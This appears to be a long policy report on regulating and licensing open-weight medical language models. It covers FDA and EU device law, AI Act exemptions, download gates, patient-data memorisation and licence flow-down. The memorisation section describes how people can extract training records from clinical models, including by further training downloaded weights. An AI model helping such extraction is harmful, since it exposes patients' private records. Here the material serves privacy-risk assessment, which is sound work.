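US law excludes some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. The current reading of that exclusion is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, which replaced a version issued earlier the same month. It is guidance and does not bind anyone, but it tells developers how the agency expects to apply the statute. A software function escapes device regulation if it meets all four of these conditions:

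1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works on medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

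The laboratory's model has a fair chance of qualifying, because the FDA lists patient summaries, including discharge papers, among the functions that can meet the third condition. The fourth condition is harder for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the software, and that the output flag missing or unexpected data for the clinician. The laboratory could help meet this condition by linking each sentence of a summary to its source note.

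The start-up's symptom checker fails the third condition because software that gives recommendations to patients or carers meets the definition of a device. A version of MedGemma that reads chest X-rays fails the first. Small changes in function can also change how the FDA treats a tool. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency will oversee it as a device.

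The lenient treatment of the first tool is new. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now use enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means the agency will not enforce the requirements for that software.

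EU law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of functions that are not devices. But in 2017, in a case brought by the French industry body Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. A licence that only requires users to "comply with device law" may therefore permit a product in the US that would need certification in the EU.

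### What a research-only label can do

A research-only label can keep a product outside medical device law if the maker's other conduct is consistent with it. BioSemi sold a system that records brain activity and said it was not for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop the sales because the system had no medical certification. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so it was not enough that doctors could have used it for one.

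The label loses its force when the maker's marketing contradicts it. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* notes that the EU rules on claims cover advertising as well as product information. In the United States, JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that labelling, claims or functionality can each bring even low-risk software under FDA oversight. In 2013 guidance on laboratory tests sold "for research use only", the FDA similarly said it would consider all the circumstances, such as whether the seller promoted the test to clinical laboratories, and not just the label.

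The agency seems to be thinking about language models in the same way. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. Innolitics reports that, under the paper's approach, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the related difficulty that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues. The discussion paper does not change policy, so these points only indicate where the FDA may go.

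Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* combines a disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment with sample code that suggests a clinical use. The disclaimer is the same as the one in Google's announcement of MedGemma 1.5, and the card describes the model as a starting point that developers must validate and adapt. The sample code includes the prompt "You are an expert radiologist" and a request to describe a chest X-ray. Google can reasonably answer that the code demonstrates a capability to developers and that nobody would mistake it for a finished product. A start-up that copied the prompt into an app for clinics could not make the same argument, because regulators would judge the app by the start-up's own claims.

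Ignoring the label does not by itself change the developer's intended purpose. If an outside doctor runs the laboratory's research model on a patient, that use alone does not make the laboratory a device manufacturer. The laboratory's legal position gets worse if it learns of the use and then helps, for example by fitting the model to the clinic's record system or quoting the doctor in a press release. The laboratory should therefore have one person check the licence, model card, demonstration and publicity against each other before release.

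### Device-like answers despite instructions

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep models within the FDA's exclusion. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the agency's criteria, told them to stay within these, and asked for help with preventive care and medical emergencies. Both models complied on preventive care. In emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's were device-like, for instance because they named a specific diagnosis or treatment.

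Emergencies are a hard case under the FDA's conditions because a clinician has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The results also concern outputs, whereas device status depends on what the manufacturer intends. They still matter to a start-up, because if its app regularly tells users how to treat a stroke, a hidden instruction not to do so will be poor evidence of the app's purpose.

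Warnings in the models' answers have also become rare. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of answers to medical questions that carried a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for language models from 2022 to 0.97% for those from 2025. A patient who uses an app never sees the licence on the weights, so if the answer contains no warning, the patient may get none.

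### Google's device terms

The HAI-DEF terms for MedGemma deal with device law more directly than any other licence discussed so far. They ban uses that could make Google a manufacturer. This ban is based on Google's legal exposure, which has little to do with the danger to patients. A start-up that sells an untested symptom checker under its own brand has probably complied with the ban, because the start-up is the manufacturer and Google is not. If it advertised a carefully tested app as "Google's AI doctor", a regulator might question Google, and the start-up would probably be in breach.

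The duty to "seek" authorisation comes closer to protecting patients, although it does not oblige anyone to obtain it. The ban on unlawful use closes this gap, because selling a device without the required approval breaks the law. This helps patients because Google can act against an illegal product without waiting for a regulator. The ban gives patients almost no protection in countries with weak device law, or from tools the FDA has chosen not to regulate.

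Google can also end the agreement if it "reasonably determines" that a regulator may deem it a manufacturer in connection with someone's use of the model, even if the user has broken no term. The user must then stop using the model and delete every copy, including fine-tuned versions. Google sets no notice period. A hospital with a MedGemma tool on its wards could lose the right to run it because a regulator in any country changed its view of model developers. Switching off a working tool at short notice can put patients at risk.

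The remaining provisions determine who bears losses. Users are "solely responsible" for outputs, and Google excludes its own liability to them as far as the law allows. Users must also indemnify Google (cover its costs) if their use injures someone or leads to regulatory proceedings. An injured patient has not agreed to these terms, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not let a manufacturer contract out of its liability to injured people. An indemnity may make a well-funded company more careful, but one from a start-up with no money gives Google little protection and does not help the patient.

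The device terms therefore do more to allocate liability than to protect patients. The hospital laboratory has good reason to copy the clause that bars users from making it a manufacturer, since it could not afford to be one. It should also add a term that protects patients, such as one requiring anyone who offers a clinical product to name the legal manufacturer in the product and publish proof of any authorisation.

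### From published weights to the hospital ward

A single product may involve a developer that publishes a medical model, a start-up that fine-tunes it into a triage tool for emergency departments, and a hospital that buys the tool.

In the EU, a manufacturer is whoever makes a medical device, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. The developer describes its model as a base for further work and doesn't claim that it can diagnose or triage anyone, so it has probably not made a device and has no manufacturer duties. The same model could become a device if the developer claimed in the model card that it detects pneumonia on X-rays. Giving the weights away would not then exempt the developer, because the regulation covers free products supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

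The US position is similar. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is clear that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. The agency has suggested a voluntary file in which model developers could give it confidential information for device makers to cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that device makers would still have to show safety and effectiveness.

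The start-up sells the triage tool under its own name, so it is almost certainly the manufacturer in both places. In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, has to certify it. The start-up needs clinical evidence, a quality system and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. It gets no warranty from a developer who released the weights "as is", so it must test for faults it did not create and may not be able to explain. One advantage it has over a competitor that uses hosted access is that its copy of the weights stays the same until it decides to change them, whereas a provider can update a hosted model after the product that uses it has been certified.

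There are few American precedents. Innolitics reports that on 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc with a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise, but MedTech Dive writes that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may be using different definitions, because Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface built around a fixed protocol.

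The hospital that buys the tool and follows the instructions is a user. It still owes its patients competent care, but it does not have the manufacturer's duties. EU law can transfer those duties to anyone, including the hospital, who changes a device's intended purpose, for example by using an adult triage tool on children, or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that hospitals' and doctors' groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. With an open-weight model, the "maker" could mean both the developer that trained the model and the start-up that built a product on it. Since the developer knows the training data and the start-up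 knows the product, a rule that named only one of them would leave out part of the evidence needed to evaluate the device.

### When the hospital builds the tool itself

EU law lets a health institution make and use its own devices without certification, on several conditions. The device must meet the general safety and performance requirements, and the institution must have a suitable quality system. The institution must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, publish a declaration about the device, review experience from its use, and not transfer the device to another legal entity.

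If the hospital laboratory runs a diagnostic model on its own wards under this exemption and then uploads the same model to Hugging Face, a regulator could say that it has transferred the device and so breached the last condition. It would be safer to treat the device and the public release as separate. The device would consist of particular weights with their interface, instructions and local test results. The public release would contain only weights, with no clinical claims, ideally from a version that the hospital does not use on patients.

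The United States has no direct counterpart for hospitals. FDA policy does not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they create software solely for their own practice and do not promote it to others. It is unclear how far this policy applies to a hospital with thousands of staff. A summariser that meets the four conditions for decision support is not a device, whoever builds it, so a hospital building one would not need to rely on this policy.

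Under the in-house route, another European hospital could lawfully build a diagnostic tool from the laboratory's weights without any regulator authorising it, but this would still breach the laboratory's draft licence clause. If the laboratory wants to allow such use, it should add an exception for health institutions that meet the legal conditions for in-house devices.

### Whether use restrictions forfeit the AI Act's exemptions

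The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, separately from medical devices. It excuses providers from some duties if they publish the weights, and information on the architecture and use, under a "free and open-source licence". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the test for such a licence, which is not simply whether the Open Source Initiative has approved it.

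To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Research-only terms, non-commercial terms, bans on redistribution and extra conditions for products with very many users all disqualify a licence.

The guidelines are less consistent about terms that forbid particular uses. The European Commission first says that a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from those that ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms. A few paragraphs later, it lets licensors add "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Those terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The second passage addresses such terms more directly, so a model whose licence includes a narrow medical restriction probably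 keeps the exemption. The table applies a plain reading of the guidelines to the licences already discussed.

| Terms | Free and open-source under the Act? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Yes | No use restrictions |
| AI Pubs RAIL | No | Permits research only |
| Meta's Llama licences | No | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence |
| BLOOM licence | Unclear | The ban on medical advice aims at safety but also covers approved and supervised tools, so it may be disproportionate |
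| HAI-DEF terms | Probably not | The ban on making Google a manufacturer protects Google, not the public |
| The laboratory's draft clause | Probably | It targets risks to patients and exempts authorised products |

A developer can put a download gate on a model without losing the exemption. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* confirms that reasonable safety measures such as user verification are acceptable if they do not discriminate unfairly. But the Commission treats collecting personal data like charging for the model, unless the data are used only for the model's security. A developer who uses email addresses collected at the gate for marketing could therefore lose the exemption.

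The exemption matters less than the debate about it might suggest. It removes the duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities, to give documentation to companies that build on the model and, for providers outside the EU, to appoint a representative there. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, get no exemption. A developer who loses the exemption because of a medical restriction mainly has to write more documents, some of which would help a start-up prepare a device application.

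### Which AI Act duties apply now

The hospital laboratory probably has no exemption to lose, because fine-tuning rarely makes someone the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power grows with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text, so if the model's size is unchanged, the threshold is a third of the original amount of text. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the laboratory would have to train on another 5 trillion. Ten billion tokens of notes and articles would be less than 0.1% of the original amount.

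If the laboratory cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold for an ordinary model becomes a third of 10²³ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so an 8-billion-weight model would reach the threshold after about 700 billion tokens. The laboratory can write its medical clause without worrying about these exemptions, which are for the companies that train the base models to consider.

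For those companies, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. EUbusiness reports that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and that models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Google released the first MedGemma models in May and July 2025, so the 2027 deadline applies to them if they count as general-purpose models.

The start-up faces a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover medical devices that contain AI and need a notified body's assessment. The duties include risk management, human oversight and record-keeping, and an open-source licence gives no exemption from them. They were due to apply to such products from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to August 2028 at the latest. The Medical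 Device Regulation already applies in full, so the start-up cannot sell its triage tool uncertified in the meantime.

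## Choosing who can download the weights

After settling the licence text, a developer still has to decide who can download the weights. The hospital laboratory could let anyone download its discharge-summary model, ask people to accept the terms first, review every application, admit only trained researchers who sign an agreement, or keep the weights to itself. Each stricter option excludes more people, including some the laboratory wants to help.

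### Open download

With an open download, nobody checks who takes the weights, and the laboratory sees a download count but no names. This option costs nothing to run and blocks no one, although the start-up with the symptom checker may still read the licence and reconsider. Its main weakness is that the laboratory has no way to contact the people using the model. If it later finds that the model omits blood thinners, it can only post a notice.

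### Click-through gates

MedGemma has the mildest kind of gate. To download Google's *medgemma-4b-it*, one of the MedGemma models, users must log in to Hugging Face and agree to the HAI-DEF terms. According to the model's page, "Requests are processed immediately", so nobody at Google reviews who should have the model.

When a user agrees to the conditions for accessing a gated model, Hugging Face shares their username and email address with the owner of the files, who can add further questions. According to Hugging Face, owners can download reports on who has access and can withdraw a user's access at any time. Withdrawing access prevents another download but does not delete the copy the user already has.

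A click-through gate takes minutes to set up, but the developer must then protect the personal data it collects. The gate will not stop the billing firm, which can open an account under an invented name. The start-up will at least be shown the terms before it builds anything, and its click may later help to show that it agreed to them. The gate's main safety benefit is probably the mailing list, which the laboratory can use to warn people about the problem with blood thinners.

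An access gate works badly when its conditions differ from those in the licence. For example, the research-only condition on Prov-GigaPath's access form does not apply to anyone who gets the model from someone else under its Apache licence.

### Reviewed applications

Hugging Face also lets owners approve each request by hand and decide what to check. The Stanford Shah Lab does this for CLMBR-T-base, a model trained on the coded hospital records of roughly 2.5 million patients. Applicants must accept a health-data licence, promise not to run experiments that harm people, complete a course on research with human data, and supply a link through which the lab can verify their certificate. They also enter their name, email address and affiliation in plain text boxes. The certificate is the strongest part of the application because someone other than the applicant issued it.

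Reviewing 1,000 applications at ten minutes each would occupy one person for more than four working weeks. Mistakes are also hard to correct. In *Gated Models*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, someone who hosts the Stanford models explains that the lab rejects some people for errors in their forms. The website gave reviewers nowhere to enter a reason, and rejected applicants saw no obvious way to apply again. A good researcher who pastes the wrong link may therefore give up. Developers who review applications should publish a contact address beside the form and, where possible, write to applicants before rejecting them.

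Stanford Shah Lab makes waiting for access less of a burden by openly releasing *clmbr t base random*, a version of the model with random weights. It is useless for research or care, but people can use it to check that their code runs before they apply for the real model.

Reviewing applications stops a start-up if it is honest about its plans. It also tends to stop small hospitals that have a sensible use in mind but no research office to help with the paperwork. A firm that falsely gives research as its purpose may well get through.

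### Pathology models that hospitals may adapt but not share

Some developers restrict who can download the weights and also use a licence that forbids sharing adapted versions. CONCH, UNI2-h, Virchow2 and TITAN, all models for microscope images of tissue, are released this way.

Developers understandably include this term because, without it, a user could fine-tune the model slightly and post the result without access restrictions, and the developer's list of users would soon be incomplete. The term also protects any plan to sell the model.

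Restrictions on sharing model weights can make hospitals repeat each other's work. Tissue slides look different between laboratories because of different stains and scanners, so a hospital may need to fine-tune a model on its own slides. It cannot then share its version with a smaller hospital nearby, even if that version works well and both hospitals have the same scanner. The smaller hospital has to apply for the original model, find pathologists to label its own slides and repeat the training. Outside researchers cannot test the first hospital's version either, so they cannot verify its accuracy figures.

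The first hospital can still publish its code and training settings, and others with access to the original model can repeat the work on their own slides. It could also share only a small classifier that runs on the original model's output, provided the terms don't count that as a derivative model. Both are poor substitutes for sharing the adapted weights. For a model whose purpose is local adaptation, the laboratory would do better to allow sharing under equivalent access restrictions.

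### Credentialed access on PhysioNet

PhysioNet is a repository run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that distributes medical data and models. It is best known for the MIMIC datasets, which contain de-identified patient records from a Boston hospital. It requires what it calls credentialed access for its more sensitive files.

Researchers first apply to become credentialed users of PhysioNet, which establishes their identity largely through people and institutions that already know them. MIMIC's instructions require students and postdocs to name their supervisor. Other applicants must name a referee if PhysioNet cannot find them in an institution's public directory, and nobody may list themselves. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) tells applicants to add an institutional email address and to remind their referee to reply promptly. ORCID, which runs a registry of researchers,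 reports that PhysioNet also uses the "trust markers" in ORCID records, which are entries added by an institution rather than the researcher.

Applicants must also take a course on research with human subjects and upload the full training report, since the certificate alone is not enough. Finally, they sign a data use agreement for the files they want. Under the agreement, users promise PhysioNet that they will:

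- use the data only for lawful scientific research;
- not try to identify any patient or institution;
- not share access with anyone else;
- keep the data secure, and report anything they find that could identify someone.

Either side can end the agreement, but the user's obligations continue afterwards. The record includes a named person, a referee, proof of training, a stated purpose and a signed promise, which is much more than a click-through gate collects.

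This route excludes the start-up, since selling a symptom checker is not scientific research. It probably also stops most casual abusers, who will not take an ethics course. But it rules out routine use in any clinic, however careful, so a developer who wants hospitals to use a model on patients cannot rely on this agreement alone.

A developer who publishes through PhysioNet relies on its staff to vet users. Approval may take several business days, according to MIMIC's instructions, and in June 2026 PhysioNet warned of "significant delays" after staffing changes. According to PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025), US rules on bulk personal data now also require it to block certain datasets for users who are in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or who have affiliations there. The blocks apply regardless of how trustworthy a particular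 researcher is.

### What happens to models trained on MIMIC

PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat any language model trained on MIMIC notes as containing sensitive information. Researchers who want to share such a model should do so on PhysioNet "under the same agreement as the source data", rather than upload it to a site such as Hugging Face. MIMIC's documentation site has the same rule.

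Me-LLaMA is one language model that its developers distribute this way. *Me-LLaMA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes versions with 13 and 70 billion weights, made by training Llama 2 further on 129 billion tokens of biomedical papers, clinical notes and general text in a ratio of 15:1:4. The notes all come from MIMIC, and although they make up only 5% of this material, or about 6.5 billion tokens, they determine the access route for the whole model. Users must also comply with Meta's Llama 2 licence, and Xie and colleagues warn against using the model for diagnosis without validation and regulatory approval.

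Several other teams have done the same. The model in *Asclepius-R* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the most similar to the hospital laboratory's, because it was built on MIMIC discharge summaries. *Clinical-T5* (Lehman and Johnson, 2023) states that nobody should pass its models to users without credentials. Lehman and Johnson's public Hugging Face page, *Clinical-T5 Models*, describes how they trained the models and directs readers to PhysioNet for the weights. They explain there that releasing a model that leaks the notes would break the data use agreement. The hospital laboratory could copy this arrangement, so that people could easily find its model card while access to the weights stayed more tightly restricted.

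Models trained on MIMIC data are not always distributed through PhysioNet. Google lists MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays and reports, among the public datasets it used to train MedGemma, yet anyone who clicks to accept the terms can download the model. Google may have separate permission from the data's owners, so a smaller developer should not assume that it may do the same and should ask for written permission before training.

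PhysioNet's rules also create demand for open-weight models by leaving many researchers with no other practical choice. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends that researchers process MIMIC data with models on their own machines. Those who use a cloud service must make sure it retains none of the data, and PhysioNet says it cannot verify what such services do.

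### How much patient data people can recover

Experiments on Me-LLaMA support PhysioNet's caution. Li and colleagues prompted the 13-billion-parameter version with 50 tokens from MIMIC records and checked whether its continuation copied the original text. The memorisation ratio was 15.32% for runs of 30 consecutive tokens, compared with 0.10% for a Llama 2 model without the medical training. For runs of 50 tokens, the ratios were 5.41% and 0.02%.

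Model size cannot explain most of the 150-fold gap. The Llama 2 model was smaller, with 7 billion weights, and larger models memorise more. But when Li and colleagues compared two versions of Meditron on clinical guidelines, the ratio for the version with ten times as many weights was only about twice as high.

Because MIMIC is de-identified, a copied passage should not contain a patient's name, and some of what the model repeats will be template wording. But removing names can leave other sensitive details in the text. In their separate test on Yale records, Li and colleagues read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 cases of potentially sensitive details, such as diagnoses, treatments and family relationships, that fall outside the standard list of protected information. Someone who already knew a patient's unusual history might recognise the patient from such details.

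The risk is clearer when the notes still contain names. Ronaghi and colleagues, whose results on sensitive diagnoses were described earlier, also measured how often their model copied training text. Given the details found on an appointment reminder, the model did so in 95.9% of the notes it generated, drawing on an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes. A relative or a member of the billing staff might know these details. An estranged partner could get through a click-through gate in a minute, but would struggle to provide a training report and a referee.

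Not every attack has worked. Ronaghi and colleagues cite a 2021 attempt to recover names and conditions from BERT, an older type of language model, after training on MIMIC notes, which recovered nothing of substance. Lehman and Johnson note that the largest version of GPT-2 memorised sensitive text, while the smallest leaked very little. These results are somewhat reassuring for people who release small models, but they are little evidence of how a model with 8 billion weights that writes whole notes would behave.

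Some tests may also understate the danger of publishing weights. Ronaghi and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn from prompts and outputs alone. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which proposes tests for models trained on coded health records, likewise assumes that outsiders can only send prompts. A person who has downloaded the weights can do more, such as training the model further so that it outputs memorised text. The laboratory should run tests of this kind before it decides how to release the model, and should treat a good result as weaker evidence that a download is safe than that a hosted service is. It could start with the code that Ronaghi and colleagues have published.

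### Keeping the weights

The strictest option is to release no weights, as Med-BERT's developers decided for their model of coded health records. This leaves no applicants to check or users to record. Withholding the weights prevents both careless deployment and deliberate misuse, unless someone steals the files. However, it also prevents other hospitals from adapting the model, and outsiders can test it only by rebuilding it from their own data. Hosted access avoids some of these problems, and a later section compares it with the alternatives.

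If a model trained on identifiable notes fails a leakage test, withholding its weights is the right choice. A signed agreement lets the hospital hold someone responsible after a leak, but the patients whose records are in the weights never agreed to take that risk.

### How gated weights get out

Access gates fail most visibly when other people repost the model. Five third-party pages for MedGemma on Hugging Face differ in how they handle its gate and its notice, the line stating that Google's terms apply. Two copies of MedGemma 1.5, from different accounts, keep the notice in the model card, but neither page shows a request to accept the terms. On a copy of the 27-billion-weight version and a compressed copy of a smaller model, the wording of Google's gate remains in the settings at the top of the model card. This does not prove that the gate works, because on Hugging Face those lines only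 determine what the prompt says, and the owner has to switch the gate on separately.

A gate can disappear without anyone meaning to remove it. A user who uploads the files elsewhere copies the notice, which is in the files, but not the gate, which is a setting on the original page. Google's terms allow people to distribute the models on conditions, so an ungated copy does not necessarily breach them, but it does make Google's list of users incomplete.

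At least one copy, a version for Android phones, keeps the original's click-through gate, and its card states that Google's terms still apply and that the model is not a medical device. Five pages are too few to show how common each pattern is, but they do show that the notice survives copying better than the gate. This is one more reason to put the important restrictions in the licence and the model card.

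PhysioNet's agreement forbids users to share access, but PhysioNet can see only which account downloaded a file, not who opened it afterwards. Research groups often work on one server. In November 2026 PhysioNet released a download tool that stores files after the first download and lets users create an access token for scheduled jobs. If a credentialed researcher leaves the files or the token where colleagues can read them, the whole group can use the model under that researcher's name. A group leader can prevent most of this by restricting the folder to people with their own credentials.

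Applicants can easily claim a false affiliation if they only have to type the name of a university and nobody checks it. An institutional email address is better evidence, though people sometimes keep one after they leave, and a reply from a referee whom the reviewer found independently is better still. None of these checks shows what an applicant intends to do with the weights. A professor with a genuine training report can still give them to a company, so the checks mainly ensure that there is a real person to hold responsible.

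### Matching the route to the model

The access route should depend on what the weights may reveal about patients and who is most likely to misuse them. If the training text was public, strict access controls protect no records, and a fraudster who is refused can use another open model. Strict controls are then justified only if the model can do something harmful that freely available models cannot. They are easier to justify for a model trained on patient records, because one leaked copy can expose people who had no say in the release.

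The hospital laboratory trained on both journal articles and ward notes, so it could make two releases. It could release a version trained only on articles and guidelines behind a click-through gate. The version trained on notes would need names removed before training, the hospital's permission, a leakage test and then credentialed access. If the second version were only slightly better at summaries, the laboratory could keep it in the hospital instead of releasing it.

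| Training data | Careless use is the main worry | Deliberate extraction or fraud is the main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Published articles, guidelines and exam questions | Click-through gate, so that users see the terms and the developer can send warnings | Click-through gate; reviewed application if the model adds a harmful ability that open models lack |
| De-identified records that the developer has permission to use, with little leakage in tests | Reviewed application with proof of training | Credentialed access under a signed agreement |
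| MIMIC records | PhysioNet, under the source data's agreement | PhysioNet, or no release if tests recover details that could identify patients |
| Records that still contain names, or any records that leak badly in tests | No release of weights | No release of weights |

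## Passing the restrictions on to modified models and applications

A download gate applies only to people who get the model from its developer. If someone fine-tunes the hospital laboratory's model and uploads the result, others can get it without visiting the laboratory's page. Many licences therefore contain a flow-down clause, which obliges anyone who redistributes a model to impose the same restrictions on recipients.

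### What Google's terms require of redistributors

Suppose the laboratory had built its summariser on MedGemma and wanted to give it to a second hospital. Section 3.1 of the HAI-DEF terms from Google allows this on five conditions. The laboratory must:

- include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in the licence or contract for its version, and tell recipients about them;
- give every recipient a copy of Google's terms;
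- seek authorisation from the health regulator where applicable;
- put prominent notices on the files it has modified;
- add a text file called "Notice" stating that Google's terms apply.

A sentence in the model card would not meet the first condition, because a model card is not binding. Neither would an Apache 2.0 licence on the weights, since Apache permits any use and Google forbids added terms that conflict with its own. Under the second condition, the second hospital receives the full terms, including section 3.1, so it has the same duties if it passes the model to a third.

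Google also counts hosted access as distribution. If the second hospital lets local doctors use the model through a website, it must put the restrictions in the website's terms of use, even though the doctors never receive the weights. It does not need to include the notice file in that case.

The clause covers only Google's restrictions. The laboratory may add its own, such as a ban on advising patients, but section 3.1 does not oblige the second hospital to pass that ban on. The laboratory needs its own flow-down clause to require that.

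### Models trained on another model's outputs

A user could try to escape the restrictions by having MedGemma write thousands of answers and training an unrestricted model to imitate them. Google's definition of a derivative model covers this case. It includes modified copies and any model made by transferring patterns from MedGemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly". Google's two examples are distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, and training on synthetic data.

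Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) used this kind of training in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write out the reasoning for 20,000 medical exam problems and fine-tuned other models on the results. If they had used MedGemma instead of GPT-4o, Google could have counted their models as derivatives, even though the models would have contained none of Google's weights.

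Google's terms do not count MedGemma's outputs as derivatives, so a doctor can file a summary the model wrote without attaching the terms to the patient's record. The exclusion is sensible, but it leaves a gap, because a hospital could also publish 50,000 MedGemma summaries of invented patients without mentioning the terms. Someone who then trained a model to imitate MedGemma on those summaries would have made a derivative without ever seeing the terms. The next section covers whether the terms bind that person.

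The phrase "perform similarly" is also open to interpretation. A hospital might use MedGemma to label notes, then use those labels to train a small program that only flags missing blood thinners. This program does one of the many things MedGemma can do, which may or may not count as performing similarly.

Outsiders can seldom check whether the restrictions have been passed on. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage problem", in which developers rarely disclose in a standard way that a model was trained on another model's outputs.

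### How the RAIL and Llama licences differ

BigScience's Open RAIL-M licence, which is two years older than Google's terms, has a very similar flow-down clause and definition of a derivative. People who share a derivative can choose other licence terms and add restrictions, but they must keep all the original use restrictions. This matters more for BLOOM than for MedGemma. A company that won a regulator's approval for an advice product based on BLOOM would still have to pass on the ban on medical advice, even though its own product breaks it. RAIL attaches its restrictions to the licence, which helps redistributors because they know what they are passing on, whereas Google can update its prohibited use policy after a derivative is already in use.

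Meta takes a looser approach. The licence on its *Llama 3.1 8B* page requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to supply a copy of the licence, keep a notice file and display "Built with Llama". It does not require them to repeat the restrictions in their own licence. Instead, each user agrees under the acceptable use policy not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes.

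Developers who train a model on Llama's outputs and distribute it must begin its name with "Llama". Developers must supply the licence only with Llama itself, derivative works and products that contain either. If a model was only trained on Llama's outputs, its developers may therefore have to use the name without having to pass on the licence's restrictions.

The terms of a Llama licence also depend on its version, so a developer needs to know which version covers the base model. According to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two texts, the licence's coverage changed from products that use Llama to products that contain it. Meta also dropped a ban on using Llama to improve other models.

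### From Llama 3.1 to HuatuoGPT-o1 to MedReason

Meta released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in July 2024 under the licence just described. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it into HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which reasons at length before answering medical questions. In January 2025 their model card, FreedomIntelligence's *HuatuoGPT-o1-8B*, listed Meta's model as the base but gave the licence as Apache 2.0. The card did not mention Meta's terms, and the model's name does not begin with "Llama".

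A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, then fine-tuned HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on 32,682 medical questions with step-by-step explanations. The text of the resulting model's card, UCSC-VLAA's *MedReason 8B*, names HuatuoGPT-o1-8B as the base. Mixpeek's *MedReason 8B*, a third-party listing that reproduces the model's machine-readable tags, shows an Apache 2.0 tag but no tag for a base model.

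The Santa Cruz group built *MedReason-Llama* directly on Meta's model and also labelled it Apache 2.0. It put "Llama" at the end of the name, although Meta's licence requires it at the start. QuantFactory's *HuatuoGPT-o1-8B-GGUF*, a compressed copy of the Shenzhen model, has the same model card as the original, including the Apache label.

The Shenzhen team also set its own restriction in an appendix to its paper, where Chen and colleagues state that the models are "not permitted for use in clinical or other industry applications" where inaccuracies could have unintended consequences. Neither the HuatuoGPT-o1-8B card nor the MedReason-8B card contains this restriction. Both cards use a question a patient might ask, "How to stop a cough?", as their sample question. An appendix to *ReasonMed* (2025), a paper on another medical model, likewise limits that model to academic research.

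| Model | Base | Licence label | Restriction on medical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | Llama 3.1 Community License | Policy bans unlicensed practice |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | None on the card; an appendix to the paper forbids clinical use |
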